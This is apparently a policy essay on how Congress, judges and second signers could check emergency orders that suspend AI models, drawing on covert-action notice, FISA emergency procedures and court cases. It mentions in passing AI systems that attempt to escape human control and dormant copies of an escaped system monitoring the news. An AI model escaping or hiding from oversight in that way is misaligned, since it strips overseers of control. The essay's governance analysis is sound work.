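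The worst failure was the Iran-Contra affair. In November 1985 the CIA flew a shipment of arms to Iran without a presidential finding. Its deputy director, John McMahon, discovered this days later and ordered staff to draft a finding that would approve the shipment retroactively. Reagan signed it in December. A new finding in January 1986 authorized direct arms sales, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. White House staff diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whose funding Congress had cut off.

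Reagan decided not to tell Congress about the sales. Several months after the January finding, Casey signed an addendum to the earlier agreement, promising advance notice whenever an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress learned of the sales from the press in November 1986. That month John Poindexter, the national security adviser, destroyed the only signed copy of the December finding, which the Independent Counsel later investigated as a crime.

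The administration said that leaks could have endangered the hostages. The U.S. Congress' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) found no evidence for this. The committees often kept secrets on which American lives depended, while the administration had shared information about the sales with an Iranian intermediary who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. The report concluded that officials kept quiet because they expected Congress to object, and that they might have dropped the plan if forced to disclose it. Instead, the plan went on for more than a year "through failure after failure".

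The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (December 1986) defended the delay, arguing that notice was still "timely" if a president waited until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. On that reading, Congress might never hear of an operation that went on indefinitely. The department's lawyers admitted in a footnote that they had written under urgent time pressure and had not covered every opposing argument.

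Members of both chambers then tried to replace "timely" notice with a 48-hour deadline. McMahon supported the deadline without exceptions, while two former CIA directors, Stansfield Turner and William Colby, opposed it. The Senate passed its bill 79 to 19 in March 1988, but the House never passed its own version. In a letter (White House, 1989), President George H. W. Bush instead promised to give late notice "within a few days" but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

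Bush vetoed an intelligence bill the following year. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi attribute the veto to advice about the notice deadline, but Bush gave a different main reason in the Congressional Record, that the bill would have treated a mere request to a foreign government or private citizen as a covert action. The law he signed in 1991 banned retroactive findings but kept the rule on timely notice "without substantive change", as he pointed out in a White House statement (1991).

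### Late and narrow notice since 2001

After September 11, the government briefed only a few members about the president's warrantless surveillance program and the CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, later told the Senate that neither program was a covert action, so the option of telling only eight leaders should never have applied, according to Secrecy News. In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide who would be told. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes, including the 180-day rule.

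Several recent operations were not covert actions, because the government openly acknowledged them, but presidents have customarily told the same leaders about such operations too. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the White House spoke to the Senate's Democratic leader but reportedly not to the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees (NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike*). That October, officials explained the legal basis for attacks on alleged drug boats only to Republican senators (Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025)).

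In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and key members of Congress received a brief notice only afterward, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The administration called the raid a law-enforcement action with military help, Scripps News reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "not the kind of mission you can pre-notify", and President Trump cited Congress's "tendency to leak", The Daily Signal reported. PolitiFact concluded that the raid did not meet the legal definition of a covert action, although officials planned and carried it out in secret.

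Eight weeks later, Rubio called the eight leaders the night before another attack on Iran and reached seven (Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026)). So officials can give advance notice of a surprise attack when they want to, and an evening is enough time to make the calls. An AI statute should also name a deputy for each leader, in case the leader does not answer.

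### What informed members can do

Under the U.S. Code, a president who has notified Congress can start an intelligence activity without the committees' approval. The eight leaders can object privately, and a president may hesitate to go ahead if all eight object. Critics complain that the leaders cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they have heard with other committee members.

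Over time, the legislative leaders who receive notice can also use funding as leverage. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills every year, so the leaders could urge colleagues not to refill it. That would have little effect on an emergency AI order, because telling a company to suspend a model costs the government almost nothing, and the order may end before the next budget.

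Notice can still discourage a bad plan, because officials have to defend it to people who don't work for the president. William Webster, whom Reagan chose to lead the CIA in 1987, agreed with a senator that the Iran-Contra affair would not have happened if Congress had been notified. The president must also keep a record of which members received notice and when, so it is harder to lie later about who knew. But these benefits depend on an accurate finding and on at least one recipient willing to challenge the president.

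### A finding for an AI emergency

Suppose thieves have copied a model's weights to a server abroad, and American intelligence officers have located the server. The officers want to break in and delete the files before the thieves make more copies. The developer still has the original, so deleting the stolen copy would not destroy the model. The finding might contain the following answers.

| Question | Answer in the finding |
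|---|---|
| What happened? | Someone copied all the weights of a named model on Thursday. The developer's logs and the cloud company's logs agree. |
| How sure are officials? | They see an 85 percent chance that this server holds a copy, and know of no others. |
| Why is this necessary? | The thieves could use the model for cyberattacks, and the host country will not act in time. |
| What may officials do? | Delete the stolen files. They may not run the model or search other files. |
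| Who takes part? | One named agency. The developer will help it identify the files. |
| Who else could be harmed? | Three businesses that rent space on the server. |
| What must stay secret? | Everything until the deletion, then only the method and the server's location. |
| When does the authority end? | When the files are gone, or after 72 hours. |
| Could this affect American politics? | No campaign, legislator or news organization is known to use the server. |

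The law already requires the finding to explain why the action is necessary and name who will take part. Most of the other answers would be new requirements. The estimate of certainty would let the committees check officials' judgment over time. If officials wrote "85 percent" in ten findings and only three of the alarms proved real, members would have good reason to doubt the eleventh finding.

These steps don't have to delay the operation. The president could approve it by telephone while an aide wrote down the decision, then sign the full finding within 48 hours. Officials could call the eight leaders while the officers prepared to break in.

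### Orders inside the United States

Covert action law would not apply if the stolen files were still in an American data center, because it covers attempts to influence conditions abroad. Most leading AI companies and many of their data centers are in the United States. If an official secretly ordered an American cloud company to cut a connection, the president would not need to make a finding or tell the intelligence committees. The confidential letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 did not require a finding or notice to the committees either.

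Congress could extend the procedure to domestic AI orders, and it would probably have a stronger constitutional case for requiring prompt notice of them. In 1986, the Justice Department based its defense of late notice on the president's authority over foreign affairs, which it contrasted with a president's "relatively limited inherent powers to act in the domestic sphere".

Secret domestic orders would also need stricter limits than foreign ones. The ban on influencing American politics covers only actions intended to do so, and a president who suspended an opposition campaign's AI tools would claim some other purpose. A better rule would cover any order likely to affect a campaign, a legislature, a court or a news organization, regardless of intent, and would require officials to tell the affected group as soon as the order took effect.

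Some measures would become public anyway, because customers notice when a model stops working. Smaller measures, such as slowing one customer's access, are easier to keep secret. The government could use them to catch a thief, but also to hinder a political opponent. A campaign whose model slowed down shortly before an election might blame the software and never learn that the government was responsible.

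### Forty-eight hours in the AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed a form of notice that would cover incidents at American AI companies. Moran, who also cosponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026, with no other sponsor (LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026)).

The sponsor's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a reportable event, such as a theft of model weights, an AI system's attempt to escape human control, or a near miss that ended well only by luck. The Secretary would have to set a faster deadline for events that pose an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. After receiving a report of such a risk, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress.

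The ten legislators are the two party leaders in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, three from each chamber. The bill leaves out the senior minority members of those committees, so a party that controlled both chambers would have eight of the ten places. Covert action law always gives each party four of eight. Adding the six senior minority members would give the parties equal numbers.

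The bill has other gaps. The Secretary must "inform" the ten members of a report but need not give them a copy. For less urgent events, the 30-day deadline as written covers only a developer's supplemental reports, so Congress might have no guaranteed date for learning of the first report. That may be a drafting mistake. The information would also be exempt from public disclosure laws, and the members would have no power to object.

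More importantly, the notice covers what happened at the company, and the Secretary would not have to tell the ten members what the government did about it. They might learn on Tuesday that a model had escaped and never learn that officials had secretly restricted three other companies' models on Wednesday. The White House adopted a reporting mandate in October 2026 after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). That mandate has the same problem, because reports to the executive do not by themselves inform Congress. An AI emergency law would need to require notice of both the incident and the order.

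### Secret orders drafted in advance

Officials also draft emergency orders in secret before any crisis, for a president to sign when one comes. The government calls them presidential emergency action documents. Goitein testified to the Senate in 2024 that little about them is public, and that what is available gives "ample reason for concern". At least a few legislators should hear of a covert action finding, which records a decision about a particular operation. But Congress may not know what powers a president plans to claim through the emergency documents until the president claims them.

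Secrecy removes much of the benefit of drafting orders in advance, because nobody outside the executive can check the drafts for mistakes or unlawful claims in time to correct them. Goitein wants Congress to require presidents to disclose the drafts and the legal analysis behind them to the relevant committees.

That requirement would not delay the response to an AI emergency, because the committees could review a draft order months before anyone needed it. Officials could still withhold technical details that would help an attacker. They have much less reason to withhold their legal theory about what a president may order an American company to do, because knowing it wouldn't help an attacker copy anything.

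### Wider notice, later publication and a power to object

The usual objection to telling more legislators is that someone will leak. How much the risk grows depends on how many people already know. Suppose 200 officials and company employees know, and each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking before the measure takes effect. The chance of at least one leak is about 18.1 percent. Telling eight leaders raises it to 18.8 percent, and telling 40 committee members instead raises it to 21.3 percent. These figures are invented, and people do not leak independently of one another, but they suggest that a president who has told hundreds of subordinates has a weak case for excluding eight legislators.

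A statute could require immediate calls to the eight leaders and written notice to both full committees within 48 hours, since eight people are easier to reach in the middle of the night than forty. Each leader should also be able to bring one lawyer and one technical adviser with security clearances, because few legislators could judge an 85 percent estimate alone.

Later publication would inform people outside the committees. The government could disclose within seven days that it had used the power, name the target within 30 days, and describe the method once it was safe to do so. If a president secretly restricted an opponent's tools three weeks before an election, voters would have at least two weeks to react. The 180-day rule in covert action law would be far too slow, and it opens the finding only to committee members.

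A fixed publication date could endanger a response still under way, for instance if dormant copies of an escaped system were monitoring the news. The law could allow a delay, but somebody outside the executive should have to approve it, because an official acting on a pretext would always ask for one.

A power to object is harder to design. If the eight leaders could cancel an order, the Supreme Court would probably strike down the arrangement, as it did the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*. The leaders would also have to decide within minutes, on evidence they had just heard by telephone. A more modest power would let any two of the eight require the president to show the finding to both full committees. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so an objection would not help a thief.

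Congress may be able to do part of this without a new law. When it created the eight-leader option in 1980, the sponsors expected the leaders to decide when to tell the full committees about an operation, and the committees to write procedures for this. The Congressional Research Service found in 2013 that the committees' rules did not appear to include such procedures. The committees could still adopt them without the president's signature, though a president who disliked them might respond by giving no advance notice at all.

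## Judges and second signatures

A judge can cancel an official's order without raising the constitutional problem that would probably defeat a veto by the eight congressional leaders. American surveillance law lets officials act first and go to a judge within days, and police officers often get a search warrant in minutes. Both practices are evidence against the third premise in the case for fast authority, that courts, like legislatures, cannot authorize a stop in time.

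### Acting first under surveillance law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 ordinarily requires a judge's approval before the government wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. A federal officer applies, the Attorney General approves the application, and a judge on a special court decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start without the judge. The procedure, from the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, runs as follows:

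1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one.
2. The Attorney General or a deputy tells a judge on the court at the time of the decision.
3. The Attorney General applies for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at the latest.
4. Without an order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.
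5. If no judge approves, the government may not use what it learned in any trial or other official proceeding. It may not use information about Americans in other ways without their consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

The surveillance stops if nobody acts, whereas an order under the AI Kill Switch Act continues until the company persuades someone to lift it.

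Congress extended the original 24-hour deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, much as it had loosened the limit on emergency pollution orders.

### The same procedure for an AI model

A legislature could adapt these steps to an order suspending an AI model.

| | Emergency surveillance | Suspension of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Attorney General | A named official, with a second signature |
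| First notice to a judge | When surveillance is authorized | When the order takes effect |
| Deadline to apply | 7 days | 72 hours, or 24 near an election |
| What the judge must find | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Probable cause that the system meets the trigger, and that the measure is on the list |
| Who argues the other side | Usually nobody | The company and its customers |
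| If the judge refuses | Surveillance ends, and the government may not use the results | The suspension ends, and the government pays compensation |

The procedure suits a suspension better than a wiretap in one respect, because the judge can hear from both sides. A surveillance judge usually hears only from the government, since telling the target would defeat the purpose. A company whose model has gone offline already knows about the order, so it can send its own engineers to the hearing. If the seven-day rule had applied to the order against Anthropic, the government would have had to bring its evidence to a judge by June 19, 2026. That was four days before a customer sued and 11 days before the government withdrew the order, ending the case without a ruling.

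The last row of the table is the weak point. Banning the use of a wiretap's results takes away most of what the government gained from it, but customers cannot get back three days of lost service. A president who needed only those three days would already have succeeded, so the deadline should be shorter near an election.

### Warrants in minutes

Federal judges have been able to issue search warrants by telephone since 1977, and some states now handle applications electronically. *Unwarranted Warrants*, a study in the Harvard Law Review, examined 33,465 applications that Utah police submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges took a median of three minutes to open an application, read it and send back a decision. If a judge is on call, the three hours assumed earlier for finding one is much too long.

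In the earlier example, a thief was copying a one-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second. Waiting three minutes for a judge has about a 0.2 percent chance of making the disconnection order too late. If there is a 50 percent chance that a theft is under way, and a completed theft is nine times as bad as a needless disconnection, the wait is worthwhile if the judge prevents at least 2 percent of needless orders. At 1 gigabit per second, the judge would have to prevent about 20 percent. At 10 gigabits per second, the wait would not be worthwhile even if the judge prevented every needless order.

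Such a quick review might not catch even 2 percent. Utah judges approved 93 percent of warrant applications on the first attempt and over 98 percent eventually, and the researchers estimate that judges skimmed or did not finish reading at least half of those they approved. High approval rates alone prove little, because officers may bring only strong cases. But some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, which suggests that approval depends partly on which judge is on duty. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions.

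A hurried judge is also unlikely to catch a lie. According to *Unwarranted Warrants*, officers committed perjury to get the warrants for the raids in which police killed Breonna Taylor in 2020 and Amir Locke in 2022.

The third premise is therefore weaker for courts than for legislatures. A judge who is on call can authorize a simple order within minutes. A small group of judges with technical advisers would probably review AI orders more carefully than the Utah figures suggest, and a fixed duty roster would keep officials from choosing the most agreeable judge.

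### What judges will and will not decide

Judges often defer to the executive in an emergency because officials know more about the danger and a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the military's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a security threat and upheld an order excluding them from the area. In 1984 a federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence that contradicted the claim. Deferring to officials because they know more makes sense only if they report what they know honestly.

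Judges are more willing to ask whether officials explained their decision and whether a statute allows it. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers, the Interior Department suspended new deepwater drilling on May 28, 2010, stopping work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, sued on June 7 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman acknowledged that a court may not substitute its own judgment for an agency's. But on June 22, he blocked the moratorium because the department had not explained why its evidence justified such a broad ban.

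The department's safety report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the ban began at 500 feet. The department apparently had not considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules. The report also implied that seven outside experts had endorsed the ban, but five of them had never agreed to it. According to a later appeals court ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), an inspector general found that White House officials had altered the report after the experts reviewed it.

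Some environmentalists thought Feldman had been far too strict. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that the decision ignored the emergency and Congress's intention that officials suspend drilling when necessary. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the lawyer David Guest argued that it would be reasonable to ground the whole fleet after one jetliner crashed. The comparison works if the other rigs probably had the same defect. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it stopped one type of plane and cited evidence linking two crashes. An order suspending every advanced AI model because one had escaped would need a similar reason to believe the others had the same flaw.

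Feldman's ruling did little to restart drilling. Six days later, a senior official told the industry that a second moratorium was coming, so companies had little reason to pay to resume work. The department issued it on July 12, with fuller reasons, and lifted it in October. The appeals court found no contempt, because the injunction rested only on the department's failure to explain the first moratorium. Southwick added that a more broadly worded injunction could have strengthened the case for contempt. An AI statute could count a reissued order as a renewal and also, once a judge has rejected an order, require a judge's approval for any further order about the same incident.

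In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Act's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. They did not decide whether either emergency was real, a question the government had argued courts could not review. Three of the six also declined to read emergency statutes more generously than others, warning that emergencies can "afford a ready pretext for usurpation" of Congress's power.

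The ruling came more than a year after the first tariffs, which Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About…Managing the Aftermath* dates to February 2025. The US trade court had ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals. It stopped on February 24, 2026, according to Adams and Reese's *Importers Continue to Eye IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. Within hours of the ruling, the administration had already imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Unlike the second drilling moratorium, the replacement had new limits, because the other law caps such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days.

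Review often comes after the harm because somebody has to sue, both sides need time to gather evidence, and a losing government can ask to keep its policy in force while it appeals. Even with an unusually fast hearing, Feldman ruled 15 days after the first complaint. A three-day suspension of an AI model would be over by then. If the government has to apply to a judge, review starts without waiting for a plaintiff.

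Neither Feldman nor the Supreme Court had to decide how dangerous the situation was. An AI law that requires written reasons and limits emergency measures to a closed list would give judges similar questions, which they are better equipped to answer than whether a model is about to escape.

### Required agreement and consultation

A colleague can stop an official's order if the law requires the colleague's agreement, but not if it requires only consultation. The U.S. Code's *Electronic surveillance authorization without court order* requires agreement for certain wiretaps that need no court order, which the president may authorize only "through the Attorney General".

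Suppose each of two officials has a 20 percent chance of signing an order issued on a pretext, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a genuine one. If they decide independently, requiring both signatures cuts the chance that a pretext succeeds from 20 percent to 4 percent, but raises the chance of blocking a genuine order from 5 percent to almost 10. If the second official copies the first, the chance that a pretext succeeds stays at 20 percent.

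Two cabinet secretaries are not very independent of each other when the same president chose both and can dismiss both. A legislator would be more independent but would raise the same constitutional problem as a veto by the eight leaders. A judge is a better choice when there are a few minutes to spare. For faster cases, the second signer could be a technical official with a fixed term, such as the head of a government AI testing center. But Congress may not be able to stop the president from dismissing that official. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had tried to prevent it.

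### When the president removes the official who refuses

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. Requiring a signature delays a president very little if someone further down the line of succession will sign.

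Refusal can still work when enough people join in. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the warrantless surveillance program that had begun after September 11. The White House renewed it without the Justice Department's signature. Comey, the director of the FBI and other officials then prepared to resign, and President George W. Bush agreed to change the program. The threat probably worked because so many resignations would have been hard to explain to the public.

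Congress can make dismissing the second signer less useful without forbidding it. If the signer refused an order, or the president had dismissed a signer in the previous 30 days, the order could take effect only after a judge approved it. The president could still act quickly in a real emergency, but would gain little by replacing the signer with someone more obedient.

### The company as a check

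An order to suspend a model usually depends on the company's engineers to carry it out, so the company can refuse. But AI companies have tended to obey, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June 2026 despite their objections.

Refusal is a stronger check on directing power because officials often need a company's help to use its technology. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the demand after finding another way into the phone.

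The usual objection to letting a company refuse an emergency order is that nobody elected its executives. They may profit from keeping a dangerous system running, and an executive who was using the system to seize power would refuse. If companies could decide whether an emergency is real, they could block measures meant to protect the public.

A company could instead check only whether an order is in proper form. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can sue a company for helping with surveillance in accordance with a court order or an emergency request. An AI statute could similarly protect companies, but only when they obey orders that have both signatures, name a listed measure, give an end date and carry a reference number from the court. Companies would have to obey such orders. Their lawyers could check the form in minutes without judging secret evidence. This check would catch an improvised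 order with no end date, like the one Anthropic received, but not a dishonest official who filled in the form correctly.

### Penalties and compensation

Railways have long punished passengers who stop a train without good reason. Perez found a 1933 rule setting a penalty of £5 for misusing the alarm. One British operator still recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in 2018. But fear of punishment can also discourage people who have a good reason, and people already hesitate. In February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes. None of them pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later.

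The law should therefore punish officials for lies but not for honest mistakes. If officials had to swear to the facts in their application to the judge, a lie would be perjury. But prosecutors who answer to the president might not bring charges, and the president could pardon anyone convicted. Congress could also let people harmed by a false declaration sue the official who made it.

Courts can order compensation without proof that anybody lied. *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court's IEEPA Ruling* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the tariff ruling, the trade court ordered the government to refund about $165 billion. More than 330,000 importers had paid the tariffs. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke counts over $86 billion in refunds so far, but says many importers must sue for refunds of payments the customs agency had already made final. This was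 a comparatively easy case, because the government had a record of what each importer had paid.

No record exists of what customers lose when an AI model stops working. A fixed daily payment based on subscription prices would avoid most arguments, though it would not cover the losses of a law firm that missed a court deadline. Customers uninvolved in the incident should receive the payment even if the shutdown order was justified. The company should receive it only if the order was wrongful, since otherwise a careless developer could profit from its own accident.

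The money would come from taxpayers, so it would not deter an official directly. But it would give Congress financial control over AI suspensions, which it otherwise lacks. A standing fund could pay for the first three days, so an official deciding at 2 a.m. would not have to worry about the budget. The government would need to ask Congress for more money to keep a model offline longer.
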